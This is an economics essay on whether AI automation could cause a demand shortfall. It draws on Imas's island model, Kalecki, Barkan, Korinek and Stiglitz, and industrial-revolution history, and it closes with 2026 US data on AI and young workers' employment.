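Even the American evidence supports a weaker claim than Citrini's. During recessions, firms may have done in two years some automation that they would otherwise have spread over ten. Displaced workers would be worse off, since losing a job does more harm when many others are losing theirs, but the total amount of automation might be the same. For a spiral to occur, recessions must cause automation that would never have happened otherwise, and none of these studies shows that.

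### Do low interest rates encourage automation?

A rate cut encourages firms to buy machines, but how much depends partly on how long the machines last. Cutting the required return from 5% to 2% reduces the yearly cost of the ordering system by 15%. The same cut reduces the yearly cost of a building that loses 3% of its value a year by 38%, but that of computer chips that lose 30% a year by only 9%, because most of the chips' cost is wear and obsolescence. Low rates should therefore encourage investment in data-centre buildings and power stations more than in chips. A company that rents AI gains only if its supplier passes the saving on.

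In Fornaro and Wolf's 2021 model, rate cuts encourage automation, but a long period of weak demand can lead firms to invest less and use people for tasks they could have automated. Weak demand then causes low productivity instead of unemployment, so someone who looked only at jobs might miss the slowdown in automation.

In Ferlaino's model, firms can give automated tasks back to people, but they would have less reason to do so once they had paid for the AI. Before the firm in the example buys its ordering system, a fall in labour cost from 1.50 to 1.40 per order can be enough to delay the purchase. After the firm has bought the system, it can't recover most of the 450 it spent, and each order costs 0.50 to process. Labour would have to cost less than 0.50 per order before the firm rehired anyone for that work, so a slump can delay new automation without reversing what is already in place.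 The firm faces the decision again when the system wears out, but by then a replacement will probably be cheaper.

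## Can an economy grow when few people earn wages?

If firms keep automating and rarely switch back, machines could end up doing nearly all the work, and most people would earn little or nothing. Imas's island reaches that point after its second invention. Its ten owners together want 200 fish and coconuts a day, the machines could supply 10,000, and the 100 workers have no income.

Lower prices don't help these workers. If the price of fish halves, someone with a wage can buy twice as much of it, but someone with no income still can't buy any. Imas expects prices to stay above zero even if labour costs nothing, because firms would still have to pay for energy, land and raw materials.

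The workers could go back to fishing and picking coconuts for one another. They would be poorer than before because the nets and ladders belong to the owners, and they would need the owners' permission to use the beaches and trees.

### When owners have had enough

To work out when output would shrink, Imas divides spending into two parts. One part rises with income. The other, baseline spending, doesn't depend on income, but it grows as goods get cheaper, until people have had enough. Output then equals

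baseline spending / (1 − *m*),

where *m* is the average marginal propensity to consume. This is how he gets the 48% fall in output mentioned in the first section. Baseline spending starts at 38 and *m* at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so output is 38 / 0.38 = 100. When labour's share falls from 60% to 5%, *m* drops to 0.235 and baseline spending rises only to 40, so output falls to 52.

The same equation gives the point at which output starts to shrink.

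| Baseline spending once prices have fallen | Output shrinks if labour's share drops below |
|---|---|
| 38 (no change) | 60% |
| 40 (Imas's example) | 57% |
| 57 | 33% |
| 76 | 6% |

Imas thinks the labour share would have to fall a very long way before output shrank. That is true only if people buy far more when prices fall. In his example they buy hardly any more, and a drop of three points is enough to shrink output. The US labour share has fallen by much more than that since the 1980s while output kept growing, so the example must leave out something important.

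The first version omits investment, which Imas adds in a second. Investment starts at 15% of output, and the capital stock is worth three years' output. After wages collapse, owners would have to invest more than half of output to keep output at 100. They invest less than that, and firms with weak sales also cut their investment, so output falls to about 37. Investing half of output every year would eventually raise the capital stock to about ten years' output, so owners would need profitable uses for more than three times as much capital as before.

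He still doubts that AI will shrink the economy, partly because he expects the change to be gradual, with people keeping work that requires physical presence or trust, or where the law requires a human decision. He also thinks governments would step in before output fell. But he expects weak demand to pull growth towards the low end of current forecasts.

### What else could owners buy?

The island's owners are tired of fish and coconuts, but they may still want other things. Imas points out that earlier generations never imagined air conditioning or video games, and suggests that AI could lead to new products for the rich, such as treatments that extend life.

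Whether workers benefit depends on what the owners want. Suppose each owner hires ten islanders as cooks and musicians and pays each of them 20 fish and coconuts a day. Everyone then has a job, and daily sales of food rise from 200 to 2,200. Ricardo and Marx both noticed that rich people's spending created many jobs for servants. But if robots can also cook and play music, the islanders will keep these jobs only if owners prefer people enough to pay extra for them.

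If the owners of machines want rockets, and machines build them, output grows while workers earn nothing. Owners might also spend their money on beachfront land or old paintings. That raises the prices of land and paintings without adding to output, and the sellers must then decide how to use the money.

### Machines that make machines

Owners could also invest everything they don't consume. Tugan-Baranovsky took this idea to its extreme around 1900. In a passage quoted in Bukharin's *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925), he imagines that machines have replaced every worker except one, who keeps them all running. Capitalists can consume as little as they like, because the economy can use its coal and iron to produce more coal and iron each year until the mines are empty. Tugan-Baranovsky admitted that this might sound like nonsense but maintained that it was true.

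He reasoned that a firm that replaces a worker with a machine stops paying for the worker's food and starts paying for the machine and its fuel. Demand moves from one kind of good to another, and the total need not fall. Total demand could even rise while society consumed less. Like Say, he thought that gluts came only from producing goods in the wrong proportions.

Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital*, objected that his only proof was a set of figures adapted from Marx. The figures balance, and anyone can extend them for as many years as they like, but this doesn't show that real businesses would behave that way.

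Bukharin argued that production must eventually yield something people use. If coal and iron serve only to produce more coal and iron, the last remaining worker might as well do nothing. If some of the coal and iron goes into textile mills and railways, the economy will eventually produce far more consumer goods than the capitalists could use.

The Polish economist Kalecki (1971) thought Tugan-Baranovsky had a good answer to this. Capitalists produce for profit, so making coal and steel is as reasonable as baking bread if it is profitable. But Kalecki thought Tugan-Baranovsky was wrong to assume that capitalists would do everything they could do with their profits. If all capitalists agreed to keep investing, each would find customers among the others, but they make these decisions separately.

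In Kalecki's example, 3% of machines wear out each year and firms build new ones equal to 7% of the stock, so the stock grows by 4%. Everything sells, and firms have no reason to stop. If they then decide, for whatever reason, to build only 6%, orders for machines fall by a seventh relative to the stock. Consumption falls in the same proportion because people in the machine industry lose income. Firms now have too much equipment, so they no longer want to build even 6%, and nothing in the economy automatically brings the old growth rate back.

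Kalecki's version is the most convincing. An economy without many consumers can grow, but the return on each machine depends on other owners continuing to invest. He thought new inventions could keep them investing, because each firm hopes to profit from using them early, but that this investment might not be enough to keep all the machines busy. AI could supply such inventions for a long time. Owners who value wealth for its own sake, like the capitalists in Fornaro and Wolf's model, would have another reason to keep building, one that Bukharin didn't consider.

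### Too little saving instead of too little spending

Owners spend too little on Imas's island, whereas "Robots Are Us", by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, describes an economy that shrinks because owners spend everything.

The owners in the model are retirees. Everyone works when young, saves part of their wages, and lives on those savings when old. Young people either write software or provide services that machines can't, which are called prayers in the model. Software and capital produce all other goods.

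Then software starts to last longer. At first this helps programmers, because firms pay more for code that stays useful. Wages rise, young people save more and the economy grows. But old code piles up, and firms need fewer people to write new code. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, describes young programmers as competing with dead ones. Once a program could beat every human at chess, for example, nobody needed to pay for a better one. Programmers move into services and push down wages there too. Young people then have less to save, and their savings are the next generation's only source of capital.

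Imas reports two of the simulations, in which the share of code that survives from one generation to the next rises from zero to 70%. If young people save a fifth of their wages, national income first rises by 7.8% and then settles 4.2% below where it started. Capital falls by 65%, wages by 25% and long-run welfare by 16.5%. If young people save 85%, they end up permanently better off. Each period lasts 30 to 40 years, so a government would have plenty of time to notice the problem.

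Firms in the model sell everything they make, but the economy is short of savings, so capital is scarce and earns a high return. Kotlikoff describes this as demand limiting supply, because the young can't afford to buy enough capital. In a slump caused by weak spending, however, savings are plentiful and the natural rate of interest falls, so the two theories make opposite predictions about interest rates.

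Sachs explains in *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times* that the high return can make up for young savers' lower wages if they care enough about their old age. Those who care little about it are more likely to lose overall.

The result depends on old people using up their wealth. Many economists instead model families as if they lived for ever, with owners leaving their machines to their descendants. Kotlikoff thinks this is unrealistic because he sees little evidence that older generations care about later ones. But Beach and colleagues estimate that the richest fifth of Americans spend 0.8 cents a year from each extra dollar of wealth, which implies that they would spend only about 24 cents of it in 30 years. Most of the capital would be left for their heirs, whatever the owners' motives. An overall shortage of capital therefore seems less likely than most young people having too little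 of it.

In *Robots: Curse or Blessing?*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda find cases where a small rise in robots' productivity makes people worse off in the long run but a large rise makes them better off. They also find that transfers between generations can ensure that everyone gains.

*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) gets a similar result from careers instead of savings. Suppose a career pays 40 in its junior years and 100 in its senior years. So-so automation of junior work moves 5 of that pay to the senior years, leaving 35 and 105. The total is still 140, but the money comes later, so the career is less attractive to people who discount future income. Some of them choose jobs that need no experience and pay, say, 64 in both periods. Those people now produce 128 over their lives instead of 140. If automation saves firms only a little, this loss outweighs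 the saving and total output falls. Workers who were already senior when the technology arrived gain the most.

### When people stop working

Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, models an economy in which one firm is the only employer and the only seller of goods. The firm has a fixed amount of capital, which it can combine with workers or run with AI alone. People refuse to work below a certain wage.

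Better AI changes nothing at first, but once it passes a threshold, small further improvements are enough for the firm to replace its whole workforce. The table is based on the model's equations, with the original output set at 100.

| | Workers and capital | AI and capital |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 60 |
| Wages | 46 | 0 |
| Left for owners | 54 | 60 |

The firm gives up 40 in output because it saves 46 in wages. Like Ricardo's capitalist, it has no reason to care about total output. If AI keeps improving, output rises again and passes its old level once AI is about two thirds more productive than it was at the switch. Barkan warns that the fall in output might cause a financial crisis that stops AI from improving that much.

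Barkan's equations give a fall of about 45% even if many firms compete for workers and customers, though Barkan emphasises the lack of competition. The fall comes from the fixed amount of capital and the lowest wage people will accept. Once AI can use the capital well by itself, a worker who shares that capital adds less than this wage, so nobody works. If the same people kept working however low the wage, output would rise slightly. Wicksell's example worked in much the same way when workers couldn't live on less than 500 shillings.

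Barkan gives two reasons why people might refuse low wages. They may have another income, such as a basic income, or the wage may be too low to keep them alive. Output falls by about the same amount in both cases, but people with another income have more free time, while those who can't live on the wage starve.

### Who owns the machines?

Growth and living standards on the island also don't have to change together. Suppose each worker wants to eat as much as an owner does, and the machines can make either food or more machines.

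| What happens to the spare capacity | Food for owners | Food for workers | New machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays idle | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Owners hire the workers as cooks and musicians | 200 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,200, plus the services |
| Owners build more machines | 200 | 0 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Everyone owns an equal share of the machines | 200 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,200 |

Output is highest when the owners build more machines, but the workers get none of that output. Yet the owners could feed the workers at very little cost, because most of the machines are idle.

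*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) examines when the winners from a new technology could compensate the losers. If markets work well and redistribution costs nothing, the winners always could, but they may not. If taxes discourage a lot of production, full compensation may be impossible, and workers would be right to oppose the technology. Badly working markets can also make full compensation impossible, even when redistribution is free. In Barkan's model, owners gain 6 when workers lose 46 in wages, so the owners can't replace those wages in full until AI improves.

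Compensation may be easier in the long run. Firms can keep building machines, so Korinek and Stiglitz expect the gains to go to owners of whatever people can't produce more of, such as land. Taxing land doesn't reduce its supply. In the earlier example where 300 robots joined 100 workers on a fixed amount of land, workers' pay fell from 50 to 25 while landowners' income rose from 50 to 100. Taxing the landowners 25 and giving it to the workers would restore the workers' income and leave the landowners with 75, which is 50% more than before.

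Korinek and Stiglitz also argue that a perfect market would have arranged compensation. People who didn't yet know whether they would be workers or innovators would have bought insurance against losing their wages to machines. In reality, nobody could buy this insurance before anyone had thought of the machines. Innovators as a group may want to share their gains to avoid a political backlash, but each has little effect on inequality and would rather pay less tax. Kotlikoff adds that wealthy owners may move their capital abroad if a government threatens to take it.

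Imas prefers to spread ownership before wages disappear, through a public fund that holds shares and pays dividends to everyone. Alaska and the United Arab Emirates already have public wealth funds. Dividends would give people without wages money to spend, and firms would sell more basic goods such as groceries and fewer luxuries such as yachts. The fund could also reinvest some of its income, which would help with the shortage of savings described in "Robots Are Us". Imas would not let people sell their stakes, because some would then end up with neither wages nor capital.

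A fund would have to be enormous to replace wages by itself. In Imas's example, with labour's share at 5%, workers would need to own about 55% of all capital to keep output at 100, assuming they spent dividends as freely as wages. If labour's share fell only to 50%, owning about 14% would be enough. The government would also have to buy the shares with taxes or borrowing, or require companies to hand them over.

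*Life after work*, published by Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation, argues that most people would do well even without such a fund. Many families already own a pension or a home, and full automation would make the world so much richer that a small amount of capital could pay for a comfortable retirement. The amount needed depends on how much the assets grow. A family with $20,000 in shares that earn 5% a year receives $1,000, so its shares would have to become 30 times as valuable to provide $30,000 a year.

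People who own nothing would not benefit from even very fast growth of this kind. Mechanize considers this a small risk in rich democracies, because countries have redistributed more as they have grown richer. Korinek and Stiglitz are less confident. They argue that innovators during the industrial revolution had an interest in paying for workers' education, and that nearly everyone's wages eventually rose. Owners of machines that can do every job would not have that reason to share the gains.

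## What happened to demand when earlier work was mechanised?

Nearly everyone's wages eventually rose in industrial Britain, but workers waited decades. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this delay after Friedrich Engels, who described English workers' poverty in 1845. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

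Allen estimates that the yearly return on capital doubled during the first period, from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Investment rose from about 6% of national output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. If lost wages had made further mechanisation a bad investment, profits should have suffered and investment should have slowed.

### Profits that paid for more machines

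Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits and landlords about a seventh of their rents. So if £10 moved from wages to profits, consumption fell by only about £2, and that money helped to pay for mills, houses and canals. In the first worked example, owners saved half of their profits and firms had no use for the extra saving. British owners saved a smaller share, and the economy needed more capital.

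The economy needed more capital because capital and labour were poor substitutes for each other. The new techniques required machines, and the growing towns required houses and drains, however cheap workers were. Profits had to rise before owners saved enough to pay for this, and in Allen's account wages caught up once they had. Population growth delayed wage growth further. When Allen reran his model without population growth, wages rose almost in line with output.

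The model can't show whether Britain was short of customers, because it assumes that all savings become investment. The profit rate is better evidence, since Allen calculated it from data on output, wages, rents and capital. The return on capital probably couldn't have doubled if firms had been running out of buyers, though averages over long periods could hide slumps of a few years.

### Did workers' share of income fall?

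Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes that workers' share of income fell much. Allen measured wages against the prices of what workers bought, which was mostly food. But Britain increasingly produced cotton cloth, which was getting cheaper. Suppose a worker earns 10 shillings, the price of bread stays the same and the price of cloth halves. He can't buy any more bread, but his employer has to sell twice as much cloth to pay him. To find workers' share of income, Crafts therefore measures wages against the prices of what the economy produced.

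By his figures, output per worker rose by 44% between 1770 and 1840. Wages rose by 27% when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought, and by 40% when adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced. The next table compares his estimates of labour's share of income with those of Allen and Gregory Clark, another economic historian.

| Labour's share of national income | 1800 | 1820 | 1840 |
|---|---|---|---|
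| Allen | 56% | 48% | 49% |
| Crafts | 56% | 59% | 59% |
| Clark | 58% | 61% | 65% |

Crafts also finds that capital's share of income rose from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%. At Allen's saving rates, moving £10 of income from landlords to capitalists would have reduced consumption by less than £1.

Historians also disagree about how much real wages rose between 1780 and 1840, with estimates ranging from 12% to Clark's 46.5%. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, estimate 35%. They used the pay of workers hired by the year because nobody knows how many days a year day labourers worked. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher estimates. Allen rejects Clark's price index and adds that even Clark's figures show a pause in wage growth.

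When Allen checked his result in money values, he still found that labour's share fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But according to Crafts, Allen's later work with tables of incomes by social class puts the share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. The share probably fell only a little, if at all. Britain is therefore a weaker test of the argument about lost customers than it first appears, because firms as a whole may not have lost many. Mechanisation also took effect slowly. Crafts calculates that steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830.

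### The handloom weavers

Some workers lost most of their income, whatever happened to average income. Spinning machines made yarn cheap in the 1780s, and the handloom weavers who wove it into cloth at home did very well for two decades. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, their pay then fell from 240 pence (£1) a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. Crafts cites 75 pence for 1830.

Power looms can't explain all of the early fall in pay. Britain had only 2,400 of them in 1813, when it had 212,000 handloom weavers, and the early ones were hardly faster than a handloom. Yet average pay across the cotton industry fell by a quarter between 1806 and 1815. Weaving was easy to learn, and people kept joining the trade, which probably also held down pay. By the mid-1820s a power loom was up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom. The number of handloom weavers peaked at about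 240,000 and had dropped to 43,000 by 1850.

The weavers' total earnings fell from £184,000 a week in 1806, when there were 184,000 of them, to £99,000 a week in 1820, when there were 240,000. That left them with roughly £4.4 million a year less to spend, and higher pay in the cotton factories made up only about £1 million of it. Shops that served the weavers must have lost sales, but the mills had other customers, and British cotton exports rose from £0.8 million a year in the mid-1780s to £18.7 million in 1814–16.

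By the 1850s Britain's cotton industry sold about 60% of its output abroad, according to *Made in America?* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2008). In the paper's model, if Britain had been almost unable to trade with North America or the rest of the world, its cotton output in the 1850s would have been nearly three fifths lower, and its income per person would have risen by 5% since the 1760s instead of 45%. Cuenca Esteban (1997) finds that the exported share of British industrial output rose almost continuously from 1723 to 1851.

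Exports explain how one industry could grow while its own workers got poorer, but not how a whole country could avoid a shortage of demand, because Britain also spent heavily on imports. Clark and colleagues assume that exports and imports were equal in value, so in their model Britain exchanged cloth for food and raw materials without adding to total spending. Foreign buyers also received much of the benefit from mechanisation. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports fell by 44% relative to the price of imports.

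Mill owners increased their stock of power looms from 14,150 in 1820 to at least 100,000 by 1833, even though handloom weavers were cheap to employ. The number rose fastest in the boom years of 1824 and 1825, so owners seem to have mechanised when sales were good rather than out of desperation to cut costs.

### Why jobs grow first and shrink later

Mechanisation at first created jobs in many manufacturing industries. In the United States, the amount of cloth a cotton worker could make in an hour rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cloth. The industry therefore needed more than three times as much labour. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) attributes this to how strongly demand responded to price.

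When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes, so each price cut led them to buy much more. Once they had enough clothes, they bought cloth for less valuable uses such as curtains, and eventually they wanted hardly any more. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Bessen estimates that this elasticity fell from well above 1 to almost zero in three industries, though he calls his estimates very rough.

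| | Early estimate | Late estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Suppose a machine cuts the labour needed for each yard of cloth by 10%, and competition cuts the price by 10% too. If the price elasticity of demand is 2, people buy about 23% more cloth and the industry needs 11% more workers. If the elasticity is 0.2, people buy 2% more cloth and the industry needs 8% fewer workers. American makers of cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused some of the later losses.

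The cotton textile industry kept mechanising after demand was saturated. Its output per hour rose more than eight hundredfold between 1810 and 2011, and most of the roughly twenty-five-fold increase in the twentieth century came while demand was becoming less responsive. Firms could no longer sell much more cloth, but they could still make it with fewer people. This is evidence against the idea that automation stops when people have bought enough.

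Bessen's model covers one small industry in a large economy, so it leaves out the effect of layoffs on sales. It also assumes that machines help workers produce more. If AI takes over a job completely, extra demand for the product doesn't bring the job back. Bessen finds that automation had eliminated only one occupation, elevator operator, of the 271 in the 1950 US census by 2010. But he limits his argument to the next ten or twenty years because AI might replace many more.

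### Did Ford pay his workers so that they could buy his cars?

The car industry was still at the early stage of Bessen's pattern when the Ford Motor Company introduced its moving assembly line in 1913. On January 5, 1914, the company announced that it would double its workers' pay to five dollars a day, according to The Henry Ford museum's *Ford's Five-Dollar Day* (2014). In the popular version of the story, Henry Ford understood that well-paid workers would buy his cars.

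Ford could not have recovered the cost of raising pay to $5 a day by selling cars to its own workers. It had about 14,000 of them, so an extra $2.50 a day for 300 days a year would have cost around $10 million. If every worker had bought a new Model T each year for about $500, Ford would have taken in $7 million, before the cost of building the cars. The Adam Smith Institute's *On Henry Ford and his $5 a day* notes that the company was soon producing 500,000 cars a year, so its own workers were a tiny part of its market.

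High staff turnover gave Ford a more urgent reason to raise pay. The Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the company had to hire more than 50,000 people in 1913 to keep those 14,000 jobs filled. Raff and Summers, in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, argue that the five-dollar day was a response to labour problems of this kind. An efficiency wage is one set above the going rate to make workers more productive or less likely to leave. After the announcement, long queues formed for jobs at Ford, and productivity and profits rose.

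Raff (1988) later rejected this explanation in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*. He argued that Ford was sharing its unusually high profits because it feared collective action by workers, which could have been very costly on an assembly line. The scheme also gave the company some control over workers' lives. According to SUNY Press' *The Five Dollar Day*, half of the five dollars counted as "profits", which workers received only if they met the company's standards of efficiency and home life.

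None of these explanations involves selling cars to the workforce. Henry Ford argued in the 1920s that a company's employees ought to be its best customers, which makes sense for employers as a group. But a single employer gets back very little of what it pays in wages, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, so Ford's wage is no evidence that firms will solve the problem of lost customers by themselves.

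### Farm machines and the Depression

Many of the people who bought Ford's cars were farmers, and the best-known argument that mechanisation caused a slump is about farming. Domenico Delli Gatti, Joseph Stiglitz and three co-authors made it in *Mobility Constraints, Productivity Trends, and Extended Crises* (2012).

Delli Gatti and colleagues start from the fact that people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. If farmers produce 10% more wheat and the price drops by 20%, their income falls from 100 to 88. Some should then leave for factory jobs, but moving costs money, and their savings, land and houses have lost value, so many stay. They buy fewer factory goods, factories lay off workers, and the jobs that farmers might have moved to disappear. Delli Gatti and colleagues think this helped to cause the Great Depression and that it ended only when war spending drew people into industrial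 work.

The loss of farm income was large enough to matter for demand. More than a fifth of Americans worked on farms when the Depression began, and Stiglitz has written that their incomes fell by between a third and two thirds from 1929 to 1932.

But cheaper food leaves other households with more money. In the wheat example, the 12 that farmers lose stays with the people who buy bread. Total spending falls only if those people spend less of it than farmers would have, or if traders keep the gain instead of passing on the lower price. Joshua Hausman, Paul Rhode and Johannes Wieland found some evidence that this happened in *Farm Product Prices, Redistribution, and the Early U.S. Great Depression* (2020). Car sales fell most in the areas where falling crop prices hurt farmers most, probably because many farmers were in debt. Hausman and colleagues estimate that lower farm prices could explain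 10% to 30% of the fall in US output in 1930.

This is good evidence that lost income in one large group can reduce sales elsewhere. The evidence that machines caused the loss is much weaker. Crop prices collapsed worldwide within a few years as trade and credit shrank, whereas tractors spread over decades. American farm productivity also grew much faster after the mid-1930s, when the economy was recovering, than before. Many economists blame the Depression mainly on bank failures and a shrinking money supply, and countries that left the gold standard early tended to recover sooner. The slump also kept people on farms because factories weren't hiring.

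American tractor sales collapsed in the early 1930s, when farmers had little cash and could hire labour cheaply. But this weak demand delayed mechanisation by a few years at most. American farms had about 250,000 tractors in 1920, more than 900,000 in 1930 and about 1.5 million in 1940.

### Telephone operators

In the same decades, AT&T was replacing its telephone operators, who connected calls by hand. The job was one of the most common for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US network, so that callers could dial for themselves. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) compares outcomes in cities that switched to dialling with those in cities that had not yet switched.

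When a city switched, most of its operators' jobs disappeared almost at once. Feigenbaum and Gross traced the women who had held those jobs through later censuses and found that, after ten years, they were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid occupations or not working.

Young women who reached working age after the switch were just as likely to have a job as those in other cities. Some became typists and secretaries, while others took lower-paid service jobs, such as restaurant work. A study of only young women's employment rate would have missed the harm to former operators, who were by then too old to be in that group. Similarly, employment among new graduates could recover even if the people AI had displaced did not.

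The switch also continued through the 1930s, although Americans gave up about 3 million telephones between 1930 and 1933. In separate work, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute AT&T's slow progress mostly to the difficulty of changing one part of a network without disrupting the rest.

Operators made up less than 1% of American workers, so national demand would barely have changed even if all of them had stopped spending. Comparing cities also can't reveal a change that affects every city equally. The study is strong evidence about who bears the loss, but it doesn't test whether much larger displacement would leave firms without customers.

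### Jobs lost in one place and gained in another

Economists have since tried to add up the losses and gains across whole economies. David Autor and Anna Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, used data on 28 industries in 18 rich countries from 1970 onwards. They measured technical progress by the growth in total factor productivity that each industry shared across many countries, which helps to exclude local causes.

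Industries with faster productivity growth lost jobs, and labour's share of their income fell. But employment grew in the industries that could now buy their products for less, and in the rest of the economy as total income rose. These gains more than offset the job losses. Labour's share did not recover in the same way, which partly supports the first claim in the chain.

Their method is less useful for testing the second and third claims. Productivity grows for many reasons besides automation. They also estimated the jobs that came from higher total income using the usual link between national output and employment. That link reflects decades in which people generally bought the extra output, so it can't predict what would happen if they didn't.

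In *Racing With or Against the Machine?* (2022), Terry Gregory, Anna Salomons and Ulrich Zierahn looked more closely at spending across 238 regions in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010, when computers were replacing people in routine work. Lower costs led to lower prices and more sales, and the resulting income supported further local jobs. Together, these effects added more jobs than the technology displaced.

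The size of the net gain in jobs depends on how much of the extra profit was spent in Europe. In a 2016 version of the study, Gregory and colleagues estimated that technology directly replaced about 9.6 million jobs. Extra sales created about 8.7 million, and spending from the extra income created about 12.4 million more, for a net gain of over 11 million. If none of the extra profit had been spent in Europe, the net gain would have been about 1.9 million.

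Most of the gain therefore depended on owners spending their profits locally, which was also the main uncertainty in the earlier estimates of lost consumer spending. Gregory and colleagues observed how costs, sales and jobs differed between regions and used a model to calculate the rest, including the owners' spending. Their lower figure is still positive, which suggests that routine-replacing technology in those years would not have caused a net loss of jobs even without that spending.

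Robots seem to have had worse effects. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how quickly those industries had adopted robots in Europe, so that local booms and slumps would not distort the result. Each extra robot reduced employment in its area by about six jobs. Some of the losses were in industries that hardly used robots, such as construction, which would be expected if people who had lost pay were spending less nearby.

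Other areas gained from cheaper goods, so the national loss was smaller, at about 3.3 jobs per robot. One more robot for every thousand workers reduced the share of adults with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. These national figures come from a model of trade between areas, because the comparison of areas can't provide them.

| Change in employment | Town with robots | Town without robots | Difference |
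|---|---|---|---|
| Robots have no national effect | −4% | 0% | 4 points |
| Weaker spending costs every town 2% | −6% | −2% | 4 points |
| Cheaper goods add 2% everywhere | −2% | +2% | 4 points |

A researcher who compares the two towns finds the same difference in every row. But if the towns are the same size and cheaper goods add 2% in both, total employment falls in two of the rows and doesn't change in the third. A fall in national demand would affect both towns, so the comparison cancels out the effect that matters most for the argument about lost customers.

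National figures don't settle the question either, because American firms added only about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that robots eliminated around 400,000 jobs nationwide over that period, a number the United States can lose in one month of a bad recession. Any effect on national spending would have been too small to distinguish from the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

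## What do the data on AI, jobs, spending and investment show so far?

By the end of 2026, AI had probably not displaced enough Americans to noticeably change national spending, just as robots had not by 2007. Consumers were still spending more than they had a year earlier, and companies were investing heavily in AI. But workers' share of income was at a record low, and some young people were finding it harder to start a career.

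### Employment as a whole

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, and that revisions took another 78,000 off the figures for September and October. The payroll survey's margin of error is more than 100,000 jobs a month, so employment may have risen slightly.

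Unemployment fell in a month without new jobs because the labour force shrank by 178,000, bringing its decline over the year to 1 million. Someone who loses a job to AI and stops looking for another doesn't count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate could understate displacement somewhat. But retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labour force. Even if all 1 million people had lost their jobs to AI, counting them as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6%.

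Analysts disagreed about the November report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", because nearly everyone who wants a job already has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a "low hire, low fire" economy. Both accounts explain why employment has stopped growing, but a shortage of workers should also make pay rise quickly. Long points out that wage growth is the lowest in over five years, which makes her account more convincing.

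### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers have also found slow hiring with few layoffs in the jobs that AI could affect most. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could do or speed up. The table shows how employment changed between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026.

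| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of jobs | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, three less exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

If young people's employment in the more exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, it would have risen from 100 to 110. Instead it fell to 89, which is 19% lower. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

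Employers mostly created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them, and base pay has hardly changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. When AT&T replaced its telephone operators, the effect on new and existing workers was almost the reverse, since the operators themselves suffered most and the next generation of young women found other work.

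Critics disputed the first version of the study as soon as it appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). One rival explanation was high interest rates, which discourage hiring in industries such as technology. The Stanford researchers answer that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

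Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) still don't claim that AI caused the gap. *No Widespread Displacement*, their summary of the update, lists several reasons for caution. Some of the divergence began before people used generative AI widely, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll records. It also shrinks when they compare jobs that require similar education. But that comparison may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is especially good at using the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks.

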